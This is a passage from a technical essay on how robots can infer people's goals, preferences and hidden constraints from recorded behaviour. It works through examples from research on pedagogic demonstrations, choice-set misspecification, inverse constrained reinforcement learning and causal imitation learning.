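| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 4 | 0, 2/3 | 0, 1/3 |

A model's prediction score is the product of the probabilities it gives to the nine actions. Model A scores $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$ and model B scores $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$, so A's score is four times as high.

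To score inference, apply Bayes' rule with equal priors and multiply the probabilities given to the nine true goals. Under either model $x_1$ can only come from goal 1 and $x_3$ only from goal 2, so those six observations each contribute a factor of 1. The three sightings of $x_2$ decide the matter. Model A gives each goal a probability of 1/2 every time. Model B gives 1/3 to goal 1, which is the truth once, and 2/3 to goal 2, which is the truth twice:

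$$\text{A: } \left(\tfrac12\right)^3 = \tfrac18 = 0.125 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \tfrac13 \times \left(\tfrac23\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{27} \approx 0.148$$

With the paper's misprinted cube, model B would score 8/81, or about 0.099, and model A would do better at both tasks. Model B guesses eight of the nine goals correctly, and model A averages seven and a half because it has to make a 50/50 guess for $x_2$.

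Inferring a person's goal depends on how much more likely their action is under one goal than under another. A model can become much better at predicting behaviour by capturing features that are the same under every goal, but this doesn't help it infer the goal. Milli and Dragan consider fitting the human model directly for inference, but this is harder to optimise because the probability of each goal depends on the model's predictions under all the others.

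In the coloured-tiles experiment, every participant played each of the eight reward functions once, so equal priors were correct. The problem there can't have been an incorrect prior, as it was in the counterexample. The pedagogic model must have been wrong in some other way that mattered for telling the reward functions apart.

### Observers who were told that someone was teaching

Results from human observers differ slightly. In their 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues showed 464 recorded routes from the coloured-tile experiment to new participants, each of whom watched one route and judged which colours were safe. The researchers told half of these observers that their partner knew about them and was trying to show them the colours, but did not tell the other half. Each half saw routes from people who had been teaching and from people who had only been doing the task, so some observers wrongly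 believed they were watching a lesson.

The person's behaviour affected observers' accuracy considerably more than what observers believed about it. Observers' odds of answering correctly were 1.5 times as high when the route came from someone who was showing, and 1.14 times as high when they received the message about teaching. For an observer who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, that means being right about 78% and 73% of the time, respectively.

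Ho and colleagues found no sign that the message helped less with routes from people who were merely doing the task. This is hard to reconcile with the ranking, which implies that reading literal behaviour as teaching should do harm or at best nothing. But the evidence is weak, because the effect of the message only just reached significance, and failing to detect a difference between the two kinds of route doesn't mean there was none. People who hear that somebody is trying to teach them may also watch more carefully, which would help with any route. The message also raised people's confidence by about 3.6 points on a 100-point scale.

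### Could a robot infer the intention to teach?

A robot could treat the intention to teach as one more unknown. Suppose half of all walkers are literal and half are the determined teachers of Milli and Dragan's example, and grass is forbidden on half of all lawns. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to both questions at once:

| What the robot sees one person do | Probability that grass is forbidden | Probability that the person is teaching |
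|---|---|---|
| One walk on the pavement | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Five walks on the pavement | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| One walk on the grass | 0 | 0.67 |
| Five walks on the grass | 0 | 0.97 |

After a pavement walk, the robot's estimate falls between the literal interpretation's 2/3 and the pedagogic interpretation's certainty, which is sensible. But the robot learns almost nothing from pavement walks about whether the person is teaching, because teachers and commuters both keep to the pavement when the lawn is forbidden. Five walks on the grass look like strong evidence of teaching only because the robot assumes that a literal walker has no preference between the surfaces. It would draw the same conclusion about someone who crosses the grass every day because it is the short way to the bus.

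Trying to detect whether a person is teaching is open to the same confounding as trying to detect their preferences. Milli and Dragan tried a version of this with their mixed model, and it didn't help their robot. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues list detecting pedagogy as future work.

How a recording was made is probably better evidence of whether someone was teaching than the movements in it. An engineer usually knows whether the data come from a session in which someone agreed to teach or from a fleet of cars on ordinary journeys. But participants in *Teaching is a Process* (2026) described several kinds of teaching objective, including particular movements, the overall goal and facts they wanted the robot to know. The study suggests that teachers may move between objectives as the robot improves, for instance from mastering a subtask to completing the whole task. A robot that recognises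 that someone is teaching would still have to work out what they are teaching at that moment.

A pedagogic robot also depends on the person following the teaching convention it expects. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours works, but so does swapping them, provided both sides expect the swap. Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on robots that are easier for people to teach. A simple literal robot may be one of them, since its reactions are easier to anticipate. This fits the office-supplies game, where all the benefit came from a person who understood how the robot would respond.

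### Where the literal reading stops being safe

For incidental behaviour, the literal assumption is the better default, because usually nobody was trying to teach. But the literal model, like the pedagogic one, still assumes that the walker was free to use the grass, knew what there was to know about it, and was pursuing the goal the robot attributes to them. If any of these assumptions is false, the person is neither $H_0$ nor $H_1$, and the ranking no longer applies.

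If the unseen fence is back beside the lawn, everyone keeps to the pavement whatever the rule is. A robot that knew about the fence would keep its probability that grass is forbidden at 1/2 and score 0.75 on the scale used in the table of payoffs. After one walk, the literal robot scores 0.72 and the pedagogic robot 0.50, so the literal reading is still much safer. After ten walks, the literal robot is also almost certain that grass is forbidden, and its score has fallen to 0.50 too. Bringing a pram on every walk would have the same effect.

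## Constraints that limited the person but are invisible to the robot

A walker might stay on the pavement because a fence blocks the lawn, because crossing it is banned, or because they dislike wet grass. The route is the same in each case, so a log of it doesn't show the reason.

The reason a person walks round a fenced lawn matters when a robot faces different limits from the person, though not when the robot only has to predict tomorrow's walk. Suppose a small delivery robot can fit under the fence. If the fence was the walker's only reason for going round, the robot may as well cross. If the owners have banned everyone from the lawn, the robot should stay off. If the walker was keeping their shoes dry, the robot needs to know whether they would mind wheel tracks, and the recorded walks provide no evidence either way.

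Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². One car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. A robot car with a stronger engine could accelerate faster but must still obey the speed limit. Scobee and Sastry count both limits as constraints, so a robot that found both with their method would still not know which one it could ignore.

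### Guessing what the person could have done

The Boltzmann model compares the action a person took with the other actions in their choice set. A log contains only the action they took, so the robot has to assume which others were available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the robot assumes the wrong choice set.

In one example, a supermarket sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheaper, has dull packaging and contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

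Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot considers two equally likely kinds of shopper, one who values the flashy pack 2 points more and one who values the plain pack 2 points more. With a temperature of 1, a single purchase of the flashy pack raises the robot's probability that the shopper prefers it from 0.50 to 0.88, and five purchases raise it above 0.999. But if the shopper noticed only the flashy pack, they would have bought it whatever they preferred, so the correct probability is still 0.50.

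The plain pack was on the shelf and the shopper could afford it, but it still wasn't among the options they were choosing between. A person's choice set can therefore be smaller than the set of physically possible actions, and a robot can't infer that choice set from a map of the shop.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that reverse the answer

Freedman and colleagues label each error with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best option was open to the person, and B if it existed only in the robot's list. The number is 1 if the robot's list omits options the person had, 2 if it includes options the person lacked, and 3 if it does both. There is no B1, because a list that only omits options can't contain one the person lacked.

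B3 is the worst class, as the lawn example shows. Suppose a fence closes the three-minute route across the grass, leaving the walker the pavement (six minutes) or a back lane (nine minutes). They want a short trip, so they take the pavement. The robot is unsure whether they want a short trip or enjoy a long one. It assumes that for every three minutes of walking, the first kind of walker loses 1 point and the second kind gains 1 point, and it uses a temperature of 1.

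| Routes the robot thinks were open | Class | Probability of "wants a short trip" after one walk | After five walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement and lane | Correct | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Grass, pavement and lane | B2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Grass and pavement | B3 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The third robot doesn't account for the fence or the lane. It infers that the walker chose the slower of two available routes and therefore likes long walks. The second robot also doesn't account for the fence, but it does account for an even slower route that the walker turned down, so the two comparisons cancel out.

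To test the classes, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person and a robot in four 20-by-20 grid worlds, each with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. The robot was given the goal's value but had to infer the person's preferences about lava and time. For each class, they drew 24 random pairs of choice sets. They measured regret as the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that was given the person's real choice set, so negative regret means the error helped.

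| Class | Robot's list | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both errors | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too long | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Both errors | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often left the robot's behaviour no worse. The high average for B3 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst of which lost 24.7 points. In those cases the person had picked the best of several poor routes, which happened to be the worst route on the robot's list. The robot then inferred that the person wanted long trips through lava.

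The symmetry between A1 and A2 arises whenever the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, $C_1$ and $C_2$. Let $G(C)$ be the reward the robot earns if it assumes set $C$. If $C_1$ is the real set and the robot assumes $C_2$, its regret is $G(C_1) - G(C_2)$. If $C_2$ is the real set and the robot assumes $C_1$, its regret is $G(C_2) - G(C_1)$. These regrets add up to zero, so the expected regret is zero when both cases are equally common.

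This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it holds only on average over errors in both directions, and a designer is likely to make the same error every time. It also requires that the person would choose the same thing from both sets, which fails when the fence removes the option they wanted most. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that randomly drawn choice sets are unrealistic. They also tested one realistic bias by simulating a person who considered only routes that end at the goal. The robot's list included one more route, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this addition produced a regret of 0.666.

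### Assuming that the person had fewer options

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options to make B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They imagine someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but lacks the skill to spill less than 75% of the coffee. A robot that compares the person's demonstration with every movement the arm could make will conclude that the person wants to spill coffee.

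Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when a person always picks the best option they have, a robot may become certain of the wrong reward function if it assumes the person had options they lacked. They also prove that if the robot leaves out options the person did have, the worst outcome is that it learns nothing, because a choice from a list of one fits every reward function equally well.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A list that is merely too short belongs to class A1, which had an average regret of 0.04 in the grid worlds. A list that is merely too long may be A2 or B2, which had average regrets of −0.04 and 0.228 respectively. A short list is therefore reasonable if it contains only options that were open to the person, but dangerous if it includes options that were not, as when the robot beside the lawn lists the fenced-off grass and leaves out the lane.

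The papers report different effects on confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot becomes overconfident when its list of the person's options is too long, and their simulations in four environments support this. In the grid worlds, robots with overlong lists tended to be underconfident. The proof assumes that the person chooses perfectly, while the robots in the grid worlds allowed for some noise in the person's choices. This difference can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated noisy people. The effect on confidence probably depends on the task.

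Waiting for people to reveal their choice set would take a robot too long, because people rarely demonstrate their worse options. Jonnavittula and Losey give the example of a fairly rational person who can either tilt a mug or turn it upside down. After 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen an upside-down mug is at most 29%.

Their method builds the list from the recorded movements instead. The robot starts with what the person did and adds three kinds of variation that the person could presumably also have produced:

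- the same movement with small random errors
- a similar movement that needs fewer joystick commands
- a similar movement in which the commands change less from moment to moment

The robot then applies Bayes' rule as usual. Most of these variations spill even more coffee, so the person's attempt now looks like an effort to keep the cup upright. The robot can go on to carry the cup better than the person did.

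Jonnavittula and Losey tested this with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to control a robot arm with seven joints. Each task made the desired movement impossible or very hard. In one, the students had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, but they couldn't rotate the arm's hand to get round it. In another, random errors disturbed the arm as they tried to stack a marker. In a third, moving the arm sideways also tilted the coffee cup it was holding.

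The students gave three to five demonstrations of each task. The new method estimated the true reward more accurately and led to lower regret than both a standard method that assumes the person can demonstrate anything and a method that adds only random errors. In a survey, the students also rated it significantly higher than both alternatives.

This is encouraging evidence from a small study, but it comes from intended demonstrations by people who were trying their best. The method treats people's behaviour as close to the best they could do, but in incidental behaviour people often stop once the result is good enough. For example, someone who shoves the shoes roughly into line on the way out still leaves a neater row than a more careless shove would have, so a robot might wrongly infer that they want perfect rows.

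The method would do less harm in the lawn example, because a robot that compared each pavement walk only with slightly wobblier or simpler pavement walks would conclude nothing about the grass.

### Adding a constraint to explain missing behaviour

Another approach, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, uses methods that infer from behaviour what a person could not or must not do. Scobee and Sastry's method starts with a known reward function, such as "get there quickly", and predicts which routes people would take if nothing stopped them. It then looks for predicted routes that people never took.

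They apply the Boltzmann model to whole routes. With a constraint $C$ in place, the probability of an allowed route $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the routes that $C$ allows. Forbidden routes have a probability of zero. If a constraint rules out routes that people were expected to take on a share $p$ of trips, the remaining routes each become $1/(1-p)$ times as likely. For $N$ recorded trips that all obey the constraint, the likelihood of the data therefore rises by a factor of

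$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{N}$$

Suppose the robot expects people to cross the lawn on half of all trips, but sees ten trips that all go round it. Assuming the lawn is forbidden makes the data $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely. Assuming instead that a route the robot expected on only 1% of trips is forbidden would make the same data just 1.1 times as likely. The constraint that best explains the data is the one that rules out the most expected behaviour without ruling out anything people did.

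The odds that a constraint exists depend on both the factor of 1,024 and how common such constraints are. Scobee and Sastry assume that all constraints are equally probable at the start. If only one lawn in 100 has a fence or a ban, the odds after ten trips are about 10 to 1, not 1,024 to 1.

The formula makes the data most likely when the robot forbids everything it has never seen. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time. At each step, the algorithm picks the place, action or feature of the environment that accounts for the most missing behaviour, and it stops when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of the objective that penalises larger sets of constraints.

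In a simulated grid of 81 squares, the algorithm recovered most of the true constraints from 100 routes. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the bottom right corner would have moved that way anyway.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle in the middle of a room. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of the squares it covered and wrongly marked three others.

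### Why a strong dislike fits the same data

Scobee and Sastry's method attributes missing behaviour to a constraint because the reward function is fixed. If the reward function could change, a dislike of grass would explain the ten trips almost as well. If the lawn and the pavement are otherwise equally good, and the walker subtracts $d$ points for walking on grass, the probability that they avoid the lawn on all ten trips is $1/(1+e^{-d})^{10}$.

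| Explanation for ten trips round the lawn | How much likelier it makes the data |
|---|---|
| Dislike of 2 points | 288 times |
| Dislike of 5 points | 957 times |
| Dislike of 10 points | 1,023.5 times |
| Fence or ban | 1,024 times |

Someone with a 10-point dislike of crossing the grass would do so on about one trip in 22,000, so a robot could not realistically watch for long enough to tell that dislike from a fence. The difference shows when circumstances change. If roadworks close the pavement and the only other route carries a 7-point penalty, a walker with a 5-point dislike will cross the lawn, while one who obeys a ban will not.

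*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) argues that where safety is critical, giving a robot an explicit set of unsafe states is better than giving it a penalty that enough reward can outweigh. That is right for real hazards, but a robot that treats every human dislike as a prohibition will refuse to do things that people would happily allow.

Scobee and Sastry handled this problem well in their experiment with volunteers by learning the reward function from recordings of people making the same walk without the obstacle. Any general dislike of the middle of the room would have shown up in those recordings. The same comparison is possible for the lawn if someone recorded the walker before the fence went up and the walker's tastes didn't change in the meantime. Most driving logs and household records don't include behaviour from before the constraint existed.

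The method also requires that nobody breaks the constraint. If one person in a thousand jumps the fence, the algorithm can no longer infer that the lawn is off limits, though it may still infer a weaker constraint. Scobee and Sastry list this as a problem for future work, and it's a serious one for incidental behaviour because people break rules when they're in a hurry.

### What different people and errands reveal

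Observing several people helps the robot distinguish a shared constraint from personal taste, because tastes vary while a fence stops almost everyone. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 1/2 to a constraint that keeps everyone off the lawn. Without such a constraint, one person in ten dislikes grass too much to ever cross it, and everyone else crosses half the time. Ten pavement walks by the same person raise the probability of a shared constraint to 0.91, and a thousand more would hardly change it, because that person may be the one in ten who never crosses. One pavement walk by each of ten people raises it to 0.997.

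This works only if people's tastes are independent. If everyone dislikes mud, a muddy lawn will look like a forbidden one. It also can't distinguish a physical barrier, such as a fence, from a rule against crossing, since both apply to everybody. Observing people with different bodies or machines may help with this second problem, because their physical limits can differ even when the rules are the same. For example, lorries and sports cars on the same road accelerate differently but share a speed limit.

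Different errands help in a similar way, because they give people reasons to go to different places. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to infer the walls of a maze from expert routes to ten different goals. It recovered approximately the right maze from all ten sets of routes, but when it had routes to only one goal, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate sets of walls and then combining them did not work, so the robot had to find one set that explained all the routes together.

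Kim and colleagues also show that to identify a constraint exactly, a robot would need as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, and the constraint would have to prevent every expert from doing better. On a lawn of 100 squares with four possible moves from each, the robot would need 400 such policies. They consider exact identification too strong a goal and prove a weaker result for robots that will face the same kinds of task they learned from. Both results require knowing the reward function for every task.

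A robot that finds a shared constraint may be able to reuse it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) transfers learned constraints to simulated robots with different bodies and rewards. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits an inferred reward into one part for the current task and another that stays the same across tasks. But a constraint is only worth transferring if it applies to the new robot, since a learned engine limit would needlessly restrict a more powerful car.

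Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, published in May, try to learn shared constraints and personal preferences at the same time. In their simulated landscape, one kind of traveller prefers grass and another prefers rocks, but neither can enter water. The algorithm receives ten routes from each kind, mixed together without labels, and repeats three steps:

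1. It estimates how likely each route is to have come from each kind of traveller.
2. It adjusts its estimate of what each kind prefers.
3. It tries forbidding squares that nobody visited, and keeps a prohibition if it makes the whole collection of routes sufficiently more likely.

The algorithm correctly inferred that one group liked grass, that the other liked rocks, and that the water was forbidden. It also marked as forbidden several ordinary squares that neither group had any reason to visit.

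On a grid of 25 squares, its constraint error (the average squared difference between the true and inferred constraints) was 0.027. The error was 0.25 for a maximum likelihood method that follows Scobee and Sastry, and 0.36 for inverse constrained reinforcement learning with a neural network. If every square is either allowed or forbidden, 0.027 corresponds to less than one wrong square and 0.25 to about six.

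A further test by Shah and colleagues suggests that separating the two kinds of traveller accounts for little of the improvement. When they reran the algorithm on the assumption that all the travellers had the same tastes, the average error over 50 runs was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 when it assumed two kinds. That difference is small given how much the results varied from run to run. One possible explanation for the rest of the improvement is that the algorithm learns the travellers' preferences from the data, while the maximum likelihood method takes the reward as given.

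The experiment is also a favourable case. The travellers were simulated, the constraint was absolute, and Shah and colleagues told the algorithm how many kinds of traveller there were, a number that does not exist for a real street. The algorithm's threshold also matters a great deal, because if it is too low, the algorithm treats a square that people merely dislike as one they cannot enter.

### Learning a limit from safe behaviour alone

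Many methods need examples of people or robots breaking a constraint, and collecting those on a busy road is dangerous. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only recordings of behaviour that obeys the constraint. Its method assumes that the expert did nearly as well as the constraint allowed, and does not use variation between people or tasks.

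The method first learns from the recordings how actions change the situation. It then takes short stretches of expert behaviour, alters the actions at random and predicts what would have happened. If an altered version would have earned more reward than the expert did, the method infers that the expert had a reason to avoid it and treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour. Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is valid if the expert is perfectly optimal and the predictions are exact, and acknowledge that neither will be quite true in practice.

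A second part of the method uses the expert's own actions. Wherever a small change to those actions would have increased the reward, a constraint probably prevented it, so the method favours constraints whose boundaries lie there.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the inferred forbidden area overlapped with the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from possible violations. In five harder tasks with simulated walking and running robots, the new method reduced constraint violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. It also earned less reward on three of the five tasks, so some of the reduction in violations came from caution.

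In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) address that trade-off by scoring each action on a mixture of its expected reward and the estimated safety of the situation. A robot can then depart from the most cautious interpretation of the recordings when the reward is high enough, at the risk of some unsafe steps.

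Both methods assume that the robot can observe the reward. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens without this assumption by replacing the true reward with a neural network's estimate. For a four-legged robot with a limit on how fast some of its joints could turn, violations rose from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. For a running robot that had to stay on one side of a line, they rose from 54 to 134. Training the network to match the slope of the true reward as well as its value reduced violations to 67 and 51, respectively. But this training requires the true reward, so someone who has only the recordings cannot use it.

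An engineer who has recordings of a year of pavement walks doesn't know the walker's reward function. If the robot assumes that the walker cares only about time, every imagined shortcut across the lawn will score higher than the recorded route, and the method will mark the lawn as forbidden, even if the walker was only keeping their shoes dry. Zhang and colleagues name uncertainty about the reward as a direction for future work.

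## Information the person acted on and the robot lacks

Suppose the lawn has no fence and no rule against crossing it. The walker likes dry shoes, so they take the grass on dry days and the pavement on wet ones. Half of all days are wet, so a robot whose camera can't detect moisture sees the walker use each surface equally often. Under the Boltzmann model, options chosen equally often have equal value, so the robot infers that the walker has no preference between them.

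If the robot copies the split through behaviour cloning, it picks the wrong surface half the time. Another year of the same logs would only make the 50% estimate more precise. To choose correctly, the robot needs logs that include another variable, such as the day's rainfall.

### Drawing what causes what

A causal diagram joins variables with arrows, each running from a cause to something it directly affects. For this lawn, arrows run from wetness to both the choice of surface and the outcome, and from the surface to the outcome. The outcome is how well the walk went by the walker's own standards, and no log records it.

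Two variables can be connected by a path of arrows even if neither causes the other. Whether the path creates a correlation depends on the directions of its arrows:

- In surface ← wetness → outcome, a common cause links the two ends. If we look only at wet days, or only at dry ones, the link disappears. Statisticians call this conditioning on wetness, and say that it blocks the path.
- In rain → wetness → surface, the influence passes along a chain, and conditioning on the middle variable blocks that too.
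- In sprinkler → wet pavement ← rain, two arrows meet at what is called a collider. If the sprinkler runs on a timer, it has nothing to do with the rain, so this path starts out blocked. Conditioning on the collider opens it: if the pavement is wet and the sprinkler has been off, it must have rained.

### When a robot with different sensors can match the person

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) ask when a robot with no record of the reward can do as well as a person who saw things the robot can't. They call the person's performance imitable if the recorded data are enough to find a policy that produces the same distribution of outcomes as the person's behaviour in every model consistent with the causal diagram.

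Their test starts by deleting every arrow that leaves the action. Any path that still connects the action to the outcome must then run through something that influenced the action. The robot needs a set of variables $Z$ that it can observe, that the action does not affect, and that together block all of these paths. If such a set exists, the robot can copy how often the person took each action for each value of $Z$:

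$$\pi(x \mid z) = P(x \mid z)$$

If there is no such set, the diagram alone can't guarantee a match. Ordinary behaviour cloning passes the test when the robot observes everything that influenced the person's action.

In the paper's main example, a drone films a motorway and records the positions and speeds of the cars. Drivers also react to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't see from above. The light affects both the driver's acceleration and the outcome, so the path acceleration ← tail light → outcome is open, and no recorded variable can block it.

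Zhang and colleagues quantify this with an example in which every variable has two values. The right action depends on the traffic and the light together, and in any given traffic the light is on half the time. The drivers always choose correctly and score 1. A robot that exactly matches how often the drivers take each action in each traffic situation scores 0.5, like the robot beside the lawn.

Without the arrow from the tail light to the outcome, drivers still react to the light, but it doesn't affect how well their action works. The remaining paths run through the traffic, which the drone records, so conditioning on the traffic blocks them. The diagram then passes the test, and the copy does as well as the drivers. In the lawn example, the equivalent is a walker who tosses a coin every morning to choose a surface. A robot can't see the coin, but it can do equally well by tossing its own.

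### Matching the person when the diagram fails

The frequencies in the data can sometimes make imitation possible even when the diagram fails the test. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome, but the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate step that the hidden factor doesn't influence. An analyst can then estimate how each action changes that step, and how the step changes the outcome among cases with the same recorded action. Combining these estimates gives the success rate the robot would get by imposing either action.

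In the example, the people succeed 82% of the time. The robot can match them without knowing the hidden factor by always taking one of the two actions, which would also succeed 82% of the time. The other action would succeed only 18% of the time if the robot always took it. The people take the better action 82% of the time and the other 18% of the time, so a robot that copied this mix would do worse, succeeding about 70% of the time ($0.82^2 + 0.18^2$).

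That calculation uses recorded outcomes. If the log doesn't contain them, the robot needs a stand-in, which is a recorded variable that carries all of the action's influence on the outcome. The robot then looks for a mixture of actions that reproduces how often the stand-in occurred in the log. Suppose it occurred 60% of the time, and imposing one action would produce it 80% of the time and the other 40%. An equal mixture gives 60%. If it had occurred 90% of the time, no mixture could match that, because the person was using information to do better than either action could do alone. Likewise, in the wet lawn example, the walker is right every day, but no rule that ignores the weather is right on more than half of the days.

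### A sensor that makes the robot worse

Giving a robot more readings to compensate for a missing variable can make its imitation worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this in another version of the motorway example, in which the tail light has no direct effect on the outcome but the data also include the braking of a car on the left. Both the tail light and the weather influence that braking, which makes it a collider, and the weather also affects the outcome. When the robot used the braking, the distribution of its outcomes differed from the drivers' by 0.2937, on a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Leaving the braking out reduced the difference to 0.0018.

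*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (July 2026) describes a case in which the damage appears later. An expert reaches a junction with two routes to its goal. The exposed route succeeds in calm weather and fails in wind, while the sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. It is windy a quarter of the time, so the exposed route also succeeds 75% of the time on average. The expert has no reason to prefer either route, so it takes whichever one it is facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three.

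The imitator can't tell which way it is facing. It has a compass, but wind reverses the reading. In the recordings the compass is still a good guide to the expert's choice, matching it three times in four, so a robot trained to predict the expert will follow it. The paper calculates what happens if the weather then becomes windy three quarters of the time:

| Policy | Success when windy 1/4 of the time | Success when windy 3/4 of the time |
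|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Follow the compass | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Ignore the compass and copy the expert's 2:1 split | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Always take the sheltered route | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The exposed route fails when the wind blows, and in those conditions the reversed compass points to it two times in three. The paper also proves that a broad family of methods that weight some recorded situations more than others would still produce the compass-following policy. The fault comes from what the robot conditions on, so no weighting of the data removes it.

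The experiments use the same idea at a larger scale. A simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze with a wind-affected compass, and a simulated humanoid does so with a vibration sensor affected by earth tremors. The causal methods leave out the misleading sensor. Two of them, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, also practise in the simulator. SQIL rewards the robot for steps that come from the expert's record and gives nothing for its own, while IQ-Learn looks for values that would make the expert's behaviour sensible. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal:

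| Method | Four legs, medium maze | Four legs, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Behaviour cloning, all sensors | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Causal behaviour cloning | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |

With all the sensors, SQIL and IQ-Learn never got above 2.4%. The last column provides little evidence, because it is based on only 100 attempts per learning method and even the expert rarely succeeded.

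The causal versions also used a short history of earlier readings, so the missing sensor may not account for the whole difference. But SQIL and IQ-Learn earned about the same reward during training with or without the causal correction, and their rewards differed only when the wind or tremors changed. An engineer who tested these robots on held-out recordings from the original conditions would have found nothing wrong.

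The two rows for behaviour cloning are the most relevant to driving logs and household records, since cloning is the only method in the table that learns from recordings alone. Cloning still depends on a correct causal diagram. In the mazes, the researchers knew the compass was misleading because they had built it that way.

### What the person knew and what merely pushed them

The tail light and the wet grass are facts the person used. Other hidden causes alter behaviour without the person taking them into account, and a robot should treat these differently. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline staff who set ticket prices. The staff know about seasonal demand and upcoming events, which the dataset leaves out. Operating costs also push the final price up or down,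 but the staff don't know these when they set their profit margin. The recorded action is therefore

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^{\varepsilon}_t$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $s_t$ is the recorded situation, $u^o_t$ is what the expert observed and the robot didn't, and $u^{\varepsilon}_t$ is noise that neither observed. For a driver, $u^o_t$ might be a tail light and $u^{\varepsilon}_t$ a crosswind. The robot should learn the response to the light and leave out the push from the wind.

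Independent slips average out, as with the absent-minded walker in the first section, but a gust of wind lasts long enough to affect both the situation and the action. It pushes the car off its line and is still pushing when the driver corrects.

A small invented example shows how badly this can mislead a robot. A driver always steers back by half of any drift. Let $z$ be the car's position a few moments ago, $u$ the push from a gust that began after that, $s$ the position now and $a$ the recorded sideways movement:

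$$s = z + u \qquad\qquad a = -0.5\,s + u$$

Suppose $z$ and $u$ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. A robot that fits a straight line to the recorded actions gets the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,s)}{\mathrm{var}(s)} = \frac{-0.5 \times 2 + 1}{2} = 0$$

The robot infers that the driver never corrects a drift. If the gusts were stronger, the slope would be positive, and the robot would learn to steer further off course.

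### Older observations as instruments

The earlier position $z$ offers a way out, because the gust had not yet begun. If we compare how $a$ and $s$ each vary with $z$, the wind drops out:

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,z)}{\mathrm{cov}(s,z)} = \frac{-0.5}{1} = -0.5$$

This is the driver's real rule. Economists call $z$ an instrumental variable, or instrument. It must be related to the present situation, be unrelated to the noise, and affect the action only through the present situation.

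Shao and colleagues find instruments in the log itself. They assume the noise has a limited horizon, meaning that the noise now is independent of the noise $k$ steps ago. The history up to that point, $h_{t-k}$, is then unrelated to the present noise, and the robot looks for a policy $\pi_h$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0$$

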